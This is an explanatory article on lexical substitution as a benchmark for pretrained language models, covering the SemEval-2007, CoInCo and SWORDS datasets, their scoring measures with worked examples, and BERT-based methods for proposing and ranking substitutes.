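# Lexical Substitution as a Test of Language Understanding in Pretrained Language Models

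## What is lexical substitution, and why use it to test a language model?

Lexical substitution is the task of replacing a word in a given sentence with other words that fit there and keep the meaning. The word to be replaced is the target word, and any word or phrase that a person or program proposes in its place is a substitute. Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, have used the task since the 2000s to test how well software handles word meaning. In 2021 a group at Stanford University released a new set of test items for it, the Stanford Word Substitution Benchmark (SWORDS), and suggested that the task could also test the language understanding of pretrained models such as BERT and GPT-3.

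In "they lost the match", an example from Jabbari, Hepple and Guthrie's *Evaluating Lexical Substitution*, "game" is a good substitute for "match". In "she struck a match", "game" makes no sense, and it is hard to think of any single word that would do much better. The right substitute depends on the sentence, so a thesaurus entry for "match" is not enough to choose one.

*SWORDS* (Lee, Donahue and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as mapping a target word w and its context c, which is one or more sentences, to a list of substitutes w′. A substitute does not have to be in the right grammatical form, so "run" is acceptable where the sentence would need "ran".

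### Fitting the sentence and keeping the meaning

A substitute has to fit the sentence and keep the meaning the target word had there. A word can easily do the first without the second. *ParaLS* (Qiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the top five substitutes a BERT-based system offered for "dry" in a sentence about salt in "such a dry continent as Australia": wet, arid, moist, humid and damp. "Wet" is grammatical, and a continent can be wet, but it gives the sentence the opposite meaning. The same system offered simple, hard, complicated, difficult and exciting for "easy" in a remark that the life of delegates is not always easy.

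A thesaurus has the opposite problem, because it lists words that are close in meaning but don't fit the context. Lee and colleagues imagine someone writing "I read an amazing paper today" to a colleague and looking for a better adjective. The thesaurus entry for "amazing" includes "incredible" and "fascinating", which would work, but also "prodigious", which is close in meaning but odd when describing a paper. Sometimes only habit makes a synonym unsuitable. Jabbari and colleagues point out that people say "strong tea" but not "powerful tea", and that "drunk" and "inebriated" suit different social settings.

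Researchers disagree about how closely a substitute must match the target word's meaning. Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022), in *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, require only that the two be related "in some sense", which may depend on the application. They accept "bike" for "car" in "My daughter purchased a new car", though most readers would say this changes what she bought. Lee and colleagues require a substitute to preserve the target word's meaning. Only this stricter view makes the task interesting as a test of understanding, because if "bike" is acceptable, a program can do fairly well by knowing what sort of thing people buy.

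### Where the task came from

Lexical substitution began as a way to avoid a long-running disagreement about dictionary senses. Many words, such as "bank", have several senses, and a program that processes text often needs to know which one a sentence uses. Choosing the right one is called word sense disambiguation. The standard test used a fixed list of senses, usually from WordNet, a large hand-built database of English words. People labelled each occurrence of a word with a sense from the list, and a program was marked correct when it chose the same label.

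The weakness of such a test is its list of senses. Nobody can say how many senses "charge" has, and a test that splits them finely is harder than one that lumps them together, for reasons that have little to do with the program. Kremer, Erk and colleagues (2014), in *What Substitutes Tell Us*, note that critics have faulted WordNet for both its coverage and its granularity. Jabbari and colleagues doubt that there is a true answer to which list is the proper one. McCarthy raised a practical objection in a 2007 talk, *Evaluating Automatic Approaches for Word Meaning Discovery and Disambiguation using Lexical Substitution*. A system that divides senses in its own way could be tested only after someone had mapped its senses onto WordNet's, and the mapping might mask the results.

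Diana McCarthy, a computational linguist, had proposed a solution five years earlier in *Lexical Substitution as a Task for WSD Evaluation* (2002; WSD is word sense disambiguation), which dropped the list of senses. As Dagan, Glickman and colleagues (2006) describe the proposal in *Direct Word Sense Matching for Lexical Substitution*, a system would suggest "semantically similar replacements" for a target word in its context. A program that offers "game" for "match" in "they lost the match" has evidently picked the sporting sense, regardless of how dictionaries number that sense or whether the program has a dictionary. Jabbari and colleagues add that the task is narrow enough for the score to reflect disambiguation directly, and that a program that does it well has a skill useful elsewhere, for instance in paraphrasing.

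Substitutes also capture differences that a list of senses would miss. Kremer and colleagues give two sentences that use "charge" in the same sense, a person in someone's care. In one, a friend has a "surprising young charge", and people offered "protégé" and "lass". In the other, a commander growls to caution his charges against false hope, and people offered "underling", "squad" and "troop". The substitutes differ because people took the rest of the sentence into account.

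McCarthy and Navigli (2007) organised a public contest based on McCarthy's idea and described it in *SemEval-2007 Task 10*. Eight teams entered programs that used thesauruses and counts of words from the web. The organisers then mixed the programs' answers for 100 sentences with answers from people and had three new judges rate them. The judges rated 37% of the people's answers good and 22% bad, compared with 9% and 72% for the programs. People were well ahead, though these programs were much older than today's language models.

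McCarthy and Navigli believed that the task "taps into human understanding of word meaning", much the same idea that the Stanford group revived fourteen years later. They also warned that the contest tested each program's vocabulary as much as its reading of the sentence, because the programs had to find their own candidate words. A low score could come from a poor thesaurus or a misread context, and no one could tell which from the score alone.

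### Models that learn by predicting words

By 2021 the programs worth testing were neural networks that had learned from very large amounts of ordinary text, without a thesaurus. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) defines pretraining as the training a network goes through before anyone adapts it to a particular job. The training program hides part of a text and the network predicts the hidden part, and this repeats over billions of words. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the hidden text is the right answer.

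Masked and causal language models differ in which words they can use to make a prediction. A masked language model learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, built at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Its training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random, and the model has to recover them. A causal language model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, learns to predict the next word using only the words before it. To guess the missing word in "the ___ ended in a draw", a masked model can use "ended in a draw", while a causal model reading from the left has only "the".

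A downstream task is one that a model was not pretrained on, which researchers use to see what its pretraining is good for. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples, or prompt it, which means describing the task in words and letting the model answer. Devlin and colleagues tested BERT on eleven downstream tasks, including answering questions about a passage. A model that predicts words well might have learned a good deal about language, or it might have learned many local habits of wording. Its score at predicting words does not distinguish these possibilities, but its score on a different task might.

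### Why filling a blank is not enough

Lexical substitution seems well suited to masked language models. We can hide the target word, have the model fill the gap, and take its most probable words as substitutes. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, call the training objective of such models "a natural approach" to the task. The model also outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, which gives a complete ranked list of candidates.

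However, when the target word is hidden, the model has no information about which word it is replacing. "Such a dry continent" and "such a wet continent" become the same input, so the model has to return the same list of substitutes for both. It computes P(s | C), the probability of a substitute s given the context C, which doesn't depend on the target word. Filling the blank therefore tests whether a substitute fits the sentence, but not whether it preserves the target word's meaning.

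*BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a wine, received as a birthday present, that is "too strong to drink". The intended substitute was "powerful". With "strong" hidden, BERT proposed "hot", "thick", "sweet" and "much". Most of these fill the blank well, since a wine can be too hot or too sweet to drink, but none of them means "strong".

Leaving the target word in place and asking the model what belongs there doesn't solve the problem, because the model simply repeats the word. Zhou and colleagues found that about 99.99% of the probability went to the original word, and they considered the ranking of the other words unreliable. In the wine example, those other words were "stronger", "strongly", "hard" and "much". BERT's training probably explains part of this. One in ten of the tokens it has to recover is left unchanged in the input, so when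 BERT sees a sensible word in place, the safe guess is that word.

Vladika and colleagues describe the same dilemma with a later model, RoBERTa. Hiding the target word produces substitutes that fit the sentence but may be far from the original in meaning, while showing it produces mostly inflections and synonyms of the word. Much of the work on BERT-style systems has sought a middle ground, where the model has information about the target word but doesn't simply return it. Even then, a model can suggest "wet" for "dry", as in the list that Qiang and colleagues printed, which came from Zhou and colleagues' method of letting the model partly see the target word.

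This mismatch is a fair part of the task's appeal as a test. Pretraining directly trains masked language models to predict words that fit a context, but not to preserve the meaning of a word they replace. For that, they must rely on whatever they learned about word meaning indirectly. Causal language models are usually tested differently, with a prompt that asks them to generate an answer.

### The claim of 2021

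Researchers run the test in two settings. In the generation setting, the model produces its own list of substitutes, and in the ranking setting, it orders a given list of candidates by how well they fit.

Lee and colleagues, who worked mainly in the generation setting, report that "humans substantially outperform all existing systems", and they take this as a sign that lexical substitution could serve pretrained models as a "downstream language understanding task". The systems they tested were BERT in several arrangements (including the method of Zhou and colleagues), GPT-3, and Wordtune, a commercial writing assistant. BERT and GPT-3 had no training on the task, and Wordtune's makers had not tuned it for single-word replacement. These systems date from 2018 to 2020, and published comparisons with people only cover models up to 2023, so none of these results show what models can do at the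 end of 2026.

The Stanford group built SWORDS from people's judgments of ready-made candidate substitutes, chiefly to improve tools that help writers find words. The group only suggests that the task could also test language understanding. For that to work, people must outperform models, since a test on which models already match people leaves no room to measure further progress, and models must be unable to do well without understanding the sentence. The group measured the gap between people and models, but that gap does not show that doing well requires understanding.

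How large was the gap between people and the models, and how much of it arose because people judged words they were shown while the models had to come up with their own? Could a program with an excellent thesaurus score well despite a poor grasp of the sentence? If a newer model matches people, has it understood the sentences, or has it learned which words people tend to accept?

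## How are the test sets built, and how are answers scored?

English work on lexical substitution relies mainly on three test sets. McCarthy and Navigli made SemEval-2007 for their contest, Kremer and colleagues published CoInCo in 2014, and SWORDS followed in 2021. Each item pairs a sentence containing one target word with a key, the set of substitutes that annotators gave or approved for that word. Annotators thought of the substitutes themselves for SemEval-2007 and CoInCo, but for SWORDS they decided which ready-made candidates they would use, and the two methods produce quite different keys.

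### Substitutes from memory

For SemEval-2007, McCarthy and Navigli chose 201 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that each had several meanings, and took ten sentences for each from a collection of English web text. They picked the sentences for 79 of the words by hand, because one meaning usually accounts for most of a word's occurrences and ten random sentences may well show only that one.

Five native English speakers from the UK suggested substitutes for the target word in all 2,010 sentences. They could give up to three per sentence, as long as all were equally good. They could also give a phrase if no single word came to mind, give a slightly more general word if it was close in meaning, or answer that there was no good substitute. Sentences received four different substitutes on average. McCarthy and Navigli dropped 16 sentences, including those where fewer than two people had found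 a substitute, which left 298 for practice and 1,696 for the contest.

Kremer and colleagues wanted data that resembled ordinary text, where most words have their usual sense and some have unusual ones. They took complete news and fiction documents, totalling more than 30,000 words, and made every noun, verb, adjective and adverb a target. This gave 15,629 targets in 2,474 sentences. For each target, six people paid through the online task site Amazon Mechanical Turk suggested substitutes. They saw the sentence and its neighbours on either side, and could give up to five substitutes that "would not change the meaning". If they were stuck, they could use a more general word, such as "dog" for "dachshund".

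The 847 participants included 25 who did more than three quarters of the work. These were among the reliable workers whom Kremer and colleagues invited to better-paid tasks after checking the early answers by hand. The CoInCo key therefore reflects the vocabulary of a fairly small group.

Both keys record how many people offered each substitute, and the scoring treats this number as a measure of quality. If three people thought of "glad" and one thought of "jovial", a program gets three times as much credit for "glad". But more people may have thought of "glad" either because it is the better word or just because it comes to mind more easily.

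### Ready-made candidates

Lee and colleagues built SWORDS from 1,132 three-sentence CoInCo passages, picking one target word at random from the middle sentence of each. The candidates were all the substitutes people had offered for that target in CoInCo, plus the word's entries in *Roget's 21st Century Thesaurus*. They included the thesaurus entries for every sense with the right part of speech, not just the sense in the passage, so that a program that ignores the context would have many wrong words to choose from. This gave 68,683 candidates, about 61 per target.

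The judges also came from Mechanical Turk. For each candidate, they could answer yes, no, or that they did not know the word. Yes meant "I would actually consider using this substitute as the author of the original sentence." Judges gave the third answer only 1.2% of the time, and Lee and colleagues counted it as a no.

As controls, each batch of up to ten candidates also contained the target word itself, which judges had to accept, and a random dictionary word, which they had to reject or mark as unknown. Lee and colleagues discarded any batch with a wrong answer on a control, as well as all the work of anyone who got fewer than 90% of the controls right, and replaced the discarded judgements with new ones.

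Three people judged each candidate. If all three said no, the candidate scored 0% and received no further judgments. If at least one said yes, seven more people judged it, and its score was the share of the ten who would use it. About 24,000 candidates, a little over a third, reached this second round. An acceptable substitute is one that more than half of the judges would use, and a conceivable substitute is one that at least one judge would use. The average target has 4.1 acceptable substitutes and 21.4 conceivable ones.

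Dropping a candidate after three judges reject it saves a lot of money but could lose good words. To check, Lee and colleagues had a second panel give ten further judgements on every candidate for 89 of the targets, including those that three judges had rejected. About a third of the rejected candidates would have got at least one yes from ten people, but only 0.8% would have won a majority. Researchers also use the second panel's answers to represent human performance when they compare people with models.

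The 0.8% is a share of the rejected candidates, of which there are about 39 per target. SWORDS therefore misses roughly one acceptable word for every three targets, compared with the 4.1 it contains for each. So the list of acceptable substitutes is nearly complete for the candidates people saw. The list of conceivable substitutes is much less complete, because it misses about a third of the rejected candidates, or 13 words per target.

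SWORDS exists in two versions. Lee and colleagues reported 1,250 targets and 71,813 candidates in the conference proceedings. In the revised paper, they explain that CoInCo had repeated some sentences and lost parts of others, so they repaired the passages using the original documents. Some later papers still use the old counts. For example, *Grounding the Lexical Substitution Task in Entailment* (Omarov and Kondrak, 2023) gives 1,250 sentences.

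### What judging changed

The SWORDS judges also answered a different question from the CoInCo workers. A substitute that "would not change the meaning" may still be a word that nobody would write. Lee and colleagues told judges to ignore grammar but otherwise keep a high bar, and gave examples of words to reject. These included "pronounced" for "said" in "He said he was hungry", which isn't natural, and "liquid" for "coffee" in "We drank coffee", which is too general. The CoInCo workers, by contrast, could use "dog" for "dachshund".

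The SWORDS judges found 75.7% of the substitutes that people had proposed for CoInCo unacceptable, meaning that they did not get a majority of votes. Only 28.1% of the CoInCo substitutes got no votes at all, so nearly half got some votes but no majority. Lee and colleagues believe that their wording set a higher standard, which is plausible, but they did not ask the same judges the old question. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 75.7% is due to the new question and how much to requiring a majority.

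Judging also showed that people had missed many good substitutes. In SWORDS, 42.5% of the acceptable substitutes came only from the thesaurus, so none of the six CoInCo workers had suggested them. Words that only the thesaurus supplied tended to be rarer. Among conceivable substitutes, 28.2% of them were uncommon, compared with 17.6% of those that only people supplied.

CoInCo and SWORDS sometimes contradict each other. For "man" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", four of the six CoInCo workers offered "kid", which comes to mind easily, but none of the SWORDS judges would use it because it sounds wrong when addressing a man. For "very" in "It's very reassuring", 80% of the SWORDS judges would use "extraordinarily", but no CoInCo worker offered it because it doesn't come to mind as easily.

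Of the substitutes that at least two CoInCo workers offered, only 47.2% were acceptable in SWORDS. Lee and colleagues reported this figure as 99.6% in the older proceedings version, which makes the two benchmarks seem to agree far more than they do. Only 29.3% of the substitutes acceptable in SWORDS had been offered by two or more CoInCo workers. The number of people who think of a word is evidently a poor measure of how many would use it.

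SWORDS also has problems, because a person may be willing to write a word that changes the meaning. Omarov and Kondrak checked a random sample of 50 acceptable substitutes by hand and found that 35 strictly preserved the meaning of their sentences. Another six did so only with some background knowledge. One of these was "elected official" for "representative", in a sentence about Bill Richardson going to Baghdad while he was a representative for New Mexico. Not every elected official is a representative, but a reader who knows about Richardson would take the two sentences to mean the same thing.

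Omarov and Kondrak considered the remaining nine to be errors. They propose that the original sentence and the new one must each imply the other, given ordinary knowledge of the world, and these nine fail that test. Fifty words is a small sample, and other readers might sort them differently. But if roughly one in six of the substitutes labeled acceptable changes the meaning, a program that always preserved the meaning would not get a perfect score on SWORDS.

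### How far people agree

People do not agree much about substitutes, and this limits how well any program can score. McCarthy and Navigli measured agreement by taking each pair of people and dividing the number of substitutes they shared by the number of different substitutes they gave between them.

Their example is an item with the target word "happy". The first person answers "glad" and "merry", the second "glad", the third "cheerful" and "glad", the fourth "merry", and the fifth "jovial". The first two people gave two different words between them and share one, so their overlap is 50%. The last two have no words in common. The average over all ten pairs of people is 18%, though none of the answers is bad.

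On the real data, the average overlap was 27.75%. In 74% of the sentences, a single substitute was the most popular, and agreement with it was 50.67%. One of the five people usually gave two or three substitutes where the others gave fewer. Without this person, the overlap rises to 31.13% and agreement with the most popular substitute to 64.7%, so the measure is sensitive to how many substitutes each person gives.

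Kremer and colleagues used the same measure on CoInCo and got 19.3% for pairs and 44.7% for the most popular substitute. These figures are lower than those for SemEval-2007, partly because the CoInCo workers could give up to five substitutes, which left more room to differ. When the researchers kept only the targets where exactly six people had given one to three substitutes each, the figures rose to 24.6% and 50.9%, so these paid online workers agreed about as well as the five people McCarthy and Navigli used for SemEval-2007.

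This measure does not work for SWORDS, where everyone judges the same list and different people judge different items. Lee and colleagues instead ranked the candidates by the votes of a few people from the second panel and compared this ranking with the one in SWORDS. They used rank-biased overlap, which measures how similar two ranked lists are and gives more weight to the top. For each number of judges, they repeated this 100 times with randomly drawn votes. Agreement was quite low with fewer than three judges and improved as they added more, but by less each time.

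People thinking of different good words can't fully explain the low overlap in SemEval-2007 and CoInCo, because the SWORDS judges all saw the same words and still disagreed. In the sentence "My favorite thing about her is her straightforward honesty", five of ten judges would replace "straightforward" with "blunt", one vote short of the number needed for the acceptable list. "Honest", "open" and "truthful" also miss the list by one vote. None of the four is obviously wrong, but a program that suggests them gets no credit for any of them under the main SWORDS score.

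### The older scores: "best" and "out of ten"

McCarthy and Navigli scored programs in two ways. The "best" score measures how well a program finds the single best substitute. A program may give several, but the credit is then split between them. To score an item, we add up the number of people who offered each of the program's substitutes, then divide by the number of substitutes the program gave and again by the total number of answers people gave.

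In the "happy" example, people gave seven answers: "glad" three times, "merry" twice, and "cheerful" and "jovial" once each. A program that answers "glad" and "cheerful" scores (3 + 1)/2/7, or 0.29. A program that answers only "glad" scores 3/7, or 0.43, which is the highest possible score on this item.

McCarthy and Navigli divided by the number of answers to give more weight to items on which people agreed, but this makes the scores hard to interpret. Jabbari and colleagues consider the measure unsatisfactory because a program that does the task perfectly scores well below 1. They suggest dividing by the count of the most popular answer, so that "glad" would score 3/3.

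The problem is much worse on SWORDS, where many judges vote on many words. Lee and colleagues calculated that a perfect program would get a "best" score of only 6.7 out of 100, so a score of 2.7 is about 40% of the highest possible score.

The "out of ten" score lets a program give up to ten substitutes and doesn't split the credit among them. An item's score is the share of people's answers that appear in the program's list. For "happy", a list with "glad", "merry", "cheerful", "jovial" and six random words covers all seven answers and scores 1. Wrong words don't lower the score, so a program can only gain by filling all ten places. Jabbari and colleagues regard telling good substitutes from bad ones as central to the task, and they proposed measures that subtract credit for wrong words. In one of their examples, a list with five right words and five wrong ones gets full marks for "out of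 ten" but a precision of only two thirds.

Both scores also have a version that gives credit only for the single most popular substitute. This version excludes items with no clear favourite, about a quarter of those in SemEval-2007, and treats a very good second choice as a complete failure. Jabbari and colleagues object to it on these grounds, as do Omarov and Kondrak.

### Precision and recall at ten

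Since a writing tool would show its user only a short list, Lee and colleagues score the first ten substitutes that a program gives, and a word now counts as simply right or wrong. Precision is the share of the program's words that are right, and recall is the share of the right words that the program found:

P = (acceptable substitutes in the program's top ten) / (number of words in its top ten)

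R = (acceptable substitutes in the program's top ten) / min(10, number of acceptable substitutes in the key)

When the key has more than ten right words, a program can't list them all in its ten answers, so Lee and colleagues use the "min" in the second formula to expect only ten.

A program could get a high precision by giving one safe word, or a high recall by giving everything it can think of. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

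F_a = 2PR / (P + R)

F_a uses the acceptable substitutes as the right answers. F_c is the same calculation with the conceivable substitutes, so it is more forgiving and gives credit for any word that at least one judge would use. Both usually appear on a scale from 0 to 100. The published figures for the whole benchmark combine overall precision with overall recall, rather than averaging the F scores of separate items.

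Before scoring, a script reduces the program's top 50 words to their dictionary form and keeps the first ten distinct ones, so that "zone" and "zones" don't take up two places. The scoring formulas leave out this step, but *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (Wada, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) describes it.

F_a counts at most ten of a program's words, but the average target in the SWORDS test portion has only 4.0 acceptable substitutes. On such a target, a program that always gives ten words and finds every acceptable one has 100% recall but only about 40% precision, so its F_a is about 57. It could do better only by giving fewer words when there are fewer good ones. Omarov and Kondrak criticise the existing measures because they reward a program for producing a fixed number of words regardless of how many good ones exist. They would prefer an ordinary F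 score calculated on all the words a program chooses to give. They also doubt that good substitutes have a right order, which matters because the order decides which words make the top ten.

Some of the words a program suggests will not be in SWORDS, so nobody has judged them. Strict scoring counts them as wrong. Lenient scoring removes them before picking the top ten, so lower-ranked words move up. Lee and colleagues introduced lenient scoring to make comparisons fairer. They also wanted to score the recalled answers from CoInCo and the thesaurus as if they were programs, and SWORDS was built to include every word from both sources. Under strict scoring, only the real programs would lose points for unjudged words.

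Lenient scoring favors programs that give long lists, because they still have many words left when the scorer drops one. Lee and colleagues note that their BERT-based programs gave about five times as many candidates as the others, which helped their recall under lenient scoring. Omarov and Kondrak consider lenient scores an unreliable guide to real use, because nobody gives a writing tool a list of the words it may suggest. Strict scoring, however, penalizes good words that are missing from the key.

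### An example: "zone"

Lee and colleagues give the full results for the word "zone" in "The e-commerce free zone is situated in north Dubai". People judged 18 candidate substitutes. Seven are acceptable: "sector", "district" and "area" (90% each), "region" and "section" (70%), and "range" and "strip" (60%). Ten more are conceivable, from "territory" at 50% down to "belt" at 20%, and nobody would use "band".

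For CoInCo, six people proposed nine substitutes: "area", "region", "district", "section", "city", "place", "range", "strip" and "territory". Six of these are acceptable, and the only acceptable word missing is "sector", so the precision is 6/9, the recall is 6/7, and F_a is 75. The list includes close neighbours of "sector", but also "city" and "place", which most judges didn't accept.

After BERT reordered GPT-3's words, the first ten were "district", "area", "territory", "region", "realm", "sector", "locality", "section", "quarter" and "precinct". Five are acceptable, so under strict scoring precision is 5/10, recall is 5/7, and F_a is 59. "Locality", "quarter" and "precinct" are not in SWORDS. If these ten words were GPT-3's whole list, lenient scoring would drop those three, raising precision to 5/7 and F_a to 71.

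GPT-3 gave 13 different words for "zone", so up to three more could move up into the empty places. If the judges had rejected them, the lenient precision would go back to 5/10 and F_a to 59. Lee and colleagues think "precinct" is a good substitute, so the strict score is probably a little unfair here.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues also had BERT reorder the thesaurus entries for "zone". The first ten were "district", "area", "belt", "territory", "region", "realm", "sector", "section", "circuit" and "segment".

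| List for "zone" | Words scored | Acceptable | F_a | Conceivable | F_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answers (CoInCo) | 9 | 6 | 75 | 9 | 95 |
| Thesaurus, reordered by BERT | 10 | 5 | 59 | 10 | 100 |
| GPT-3, strict | 10 | 5 | 59 | 7 | 70 |
| GPT-3, lenient, if the ten words were its whole list | 7 | 5 | 71 | 7 | 82 |

The thesaurus gets a perfect F_c because at least one judge would use each of its ten words, even "belt" and "circuit". On F_a it does no better than GPT-3 under strict scoring and much worse than the recalled answers. So F_c mostly rewards a program for producing related words, and F_a is needed to separate words most people would write from words one person in ten might.

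The example also shows that the answer key can be unreliable. A "free zone" is an area with special customs and tax rules, and "free range" means something else, yet six of ten judges accepted "range" as a substitute for "zone". The instructions told judges to reject every candidate if the target word was part of a fixed phrase, as with "emerald" for "green" in "green tea". Most of the judges either did not see "free zone" as a fixed phrase or forgot the rule. A program that understood the phrase and therefore gave no substitutes would score zero here.

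### Scoring a ranking

The usual score in the ranking setting is generalized average precision (GAP), which is high when the best-rated candidates come first. Wada and colleagues give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

GAP = [Σ I(a_i) · A_i] / [Σ I(b_i) · B_i]

Here a_i is the weight of the candidate that the program ranked i-th. On SWORDS, the weight is the share of judges who would use the candidate, and on the older sets it is the number of people who offered it. A_i is the average weight of the program's first i candidates. I(a_i) is 1 if the weight is above zero and 0 otherwise, so the sum skips candidates with zero weight. The denominator is the same sum with the candidates sorted from highest weight to lowest, so a perfect ranking scores 1, or 100 on the usual scale.

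For example, four of the candidates for "zone", weighted by number of judges, are "district" (9), "territory" (5), "belt" (2) and "band" (0). In the ideal order, the average weights after one, two and three places are 9, 7 and 5.33, which add up to 21.33. Suppose a program puts "band" first and has the rest in the right order. Its averages at "district", "territory" and "belt" are 4.5, 4.67 and 4, which add up to 13.17. Its GAP is 13.17/21.33, or 62%. Putting "band" first lowers the score by 38 points because it lowers every average after it.

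If the program instead puts the four words in exactly the wrong order, it still scores 34. Kremer and colleagues found that random rankings get a GAP of 33.0 on CoInCo and 30.0 on SemEval-2007, and Lee and colleagues found 32.7 on SWORDS. A GAP of 50 on SWORDS is therefore only about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score.

The score also depends on which wrong candidates the program has to rank below the right ones. For CoInCo, Kremer and colleagues pooled all the substitutes people had given for a word anywhere in the collection, and the program had to pick out the ones that belonged to the given sentence. If a word occurs only once, every candidate in its pool is right, and the program loses points only for ordering them wrongly. The best program they tried averaged 86 on such words. On SWORDS, the pool includes about 39 candidates per target that nobody accepted.

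The choice of sentences also matters. Kremer and colleagues ran the same program with and without information about the sentence. Using the sentence raised its GAP from 43.7 to 52.5 on SemEval-2007, but only from 46.2 to 47.8 on CoInCo. When they limited CoInCo to words with ten occurrences each, to match SemEval-2007, the gain was still only 3.6 points. They attribute this at least partly to SemEval-2007's hand-picked sentences, which show more of each word's meanings than ordinary text does. In ordinary text, a program that always assumes the most common meaning is usually right. SWORDS takes its sentences from CoInCo, but its thesaurus entries for other senses give a program more wrong words to reject.

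## How do BERT-style models find and rank replacements?

Researchers have tried many ways of turning BERT's word probabilities into good substitutes, because neither hiding the target word nor leaving it visible works well on its own. Most later methods change the information BERT receives about the target word or check its suggestions afterwards, without changing the model itself. In 2022, one group stopped using the probabilities altogether.

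Nearly all of these methods use vectors. A masked language model represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,024 in the large version of BERT). A word starts with the same vector in every sentence. Each layer of the model (large BERT has 24) then recalculates the vector using the other words in the sentence, so by the later layers "strong" has a different vector in a sentence about wine than in one about a weightlifter. Researchers compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and treat a high value as a sign that two words mean similar things.

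### Hiding the target word or leaving it visible

Lee and colleagues tested BERT on SWORDS with the target word visible and with it hidden, taking its 50 most probable words each time. Under strict scoring, F_a was 15.7 with the word visible and 10.7 with it hidden. BERT's input included the rest of a three-sentence passage in both cases, so hiding that one word lowered the score by about a third.

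Under lenient scoring the difference almost disappears, with BERT scoring 31.7 when the target word is visible and 30.9 when it is hidden. The scoring is probably the reason, because it keeps only words that came from a thesaurus entry for the target or from people who had read it. Removing the rest restores some of the information that BERT loses when the target is hidden.

For the older test sets, researchers often report precision at one (P@1), the share of sentences in which a program's first suggestion is among the answers people gave. Zhou and colleagues reported a P@1 of 9.2 on SemEval-2007 for BERT with the target word visible, but Arefyev and colleagues got 38.3 from nearly the same model. The most likely reason is how each group cleaned up the output, which alone can change scores by a large amount. Arefyev and colleagues reduce each suggestion to its dictionary form and delete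 the target word before scoring. Without the deletion, their best system's P@1 fell from 49.5 to 0.4, and without the reduction to dictionary forms, it fell by 11 points.

### Blurring the target word and checking the sentence

Zhou and colleagues partly hid the target word with dropout, setting a random 30% of the numbers in its starting vector to zero. BERT then had only a vague version of the word and had to rely more on the rest of the sentence. For the wine that was "too strong to drink", it proposed "tough", "powerful", "potent" and "hard", so the list now included the intended "powerful".

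The proposal score for a candidate x′ replacing the target word x is

s_p = log [ P(x′) / (1 − P(x)) ]

where both probabilities come from the blurred sentence. Dividing by 1 − P(x) rescales the probabilities as if the original word were not an option. The divisor is the same for every candidate in a sentence, so it doesn't change their order.

The method then checks whether each candidate changes the meaning of the sentence. It puts each of 50 candidates into the sentence, runs BERT again, and compares the vector of every word before and after the replacement:

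s_v = Σ w_i · cos( h(x_i), h(x′_i) )

Here h(x_i) is the vector of the i-th word, taken from BERT's last four layers, and w_i is a weight from the model's attention, which controls how much each word contributes to the other words' vectors. Words with a stronger link to the target get more weight. The final score is s_v + 0.01 · s_p. In the wine sentence, the similarity between the old and new versions was 0.86 for "hot", 0.92 for "tough" and 0.93 for "powerful". The similarity is clearly lower for "hot" but barely separates "powerful" from "tough".

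Most of the improvement came from this check. On SemEval-2007, P@1 was 13.1 with dropout alone and 51.1 with the check added. When Zhou and colleagues kept the check but took the candidates from BERT with the target fully visible, P@1 was still 48.6, so dropout added only 2.5 points.

Other groups have not been able to reproduce these results. Arefyev and colleagues tried without the original code. Michalopoulos, McKillop and colleagues (2021), in *LexSubCon*, rebuilt the method using parts of the code that its inventors sent them. They got a P@1 of 31.7 instead of the reported 51.1 on SemEval-2007, and 43.5 instead of 56.3 on CoInCo. Vladika and colleagues wrote their own version and got 16.7 and 23.5.

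Michalopoulos and colleagues also compared ways of presenting the target word, keeping the rest of their system fixed and leaving out the checks. On SemEval-2007, P@1 was 38.8 with dropout, 39.2 with the target fully visible, and 27.0 with it hidden. Dropout therefore probably has little or no advantage over showing the word. The sentence check has proved more useful in later methods that reuse it, but it is slow because BERT has to process the sentence again for every candidate.

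### Adding similarity to the target word

Arefyev and colleagues tried to avoid the repeated processing by combining two probabilities that a single pass can supply. P(s | C) measures how well a substitute s fits the context C, and P(s | T) measures how close it is to the target word T:

P(s | C, T) ∝ P(s | C) · P(s | T) / P(s)^β

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(s) is how common the substitute is in ordinary text. With β = 1, the formula follows from Bayes' rule if we assume the context and the target word are independent once we know the substitute. Both probabilities in the numerator tend to be higher for common words, and dividing by P(s) corrects for counting word frequency twice.

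To get P(s | T), they multiply the fixed vectors of the two words together, number by number, add up the results, and convert the sums into probabilities:

P(s | T) ∝ exp( ⟨e_s, e_T⟩ / τ )

Lowering the temperature τ concentrates P(s | T) on the closest words. P(s | C) usually gives a few words almost all the probability, and a flat P(s | T) would have no effect on it, so Arefyev and colleagues lowered τ to 0.1 for most models. With τ at 1, their best system's P@1 fell from 49.5 to 34.8. The best β for the BERT-style models was 0, which removes the correction for common words and leaves the product of P(s | C) and P(s | T).

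The extra information helped some models much more than others. On SemEval-2007, BERT's P@1 rose from 38.3 to 41.6, while RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, rose from 32.0 to 44.1. XLNet, a related model that learns to predict words from randomly chosen parts of the context, rose from 31.7 to 49.5. Context2vec and ELMo, two older models that otherwise predict a word only from its surroundings, gained the most, about 20 points each. In the ranking setting, the gains were small, and BERT's GAP even fell slightly, from 54.4 to 53.9. Small gains are expected there because the candidates are words that people offered for the same target word in some sentence, so most are already related to it.

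One SemEval-2007 sentence reads "We were not able to travel in the weather, and there was no phone." All five people replaced "phone" with "telephone". XLNet ranked "electricity" and "internet" highest, which make sense in a storm but have little to do with a phone. After Arefyev and colleagues added the similarity term, "telephone" came first once "phone" and "phones" were removed from the list.

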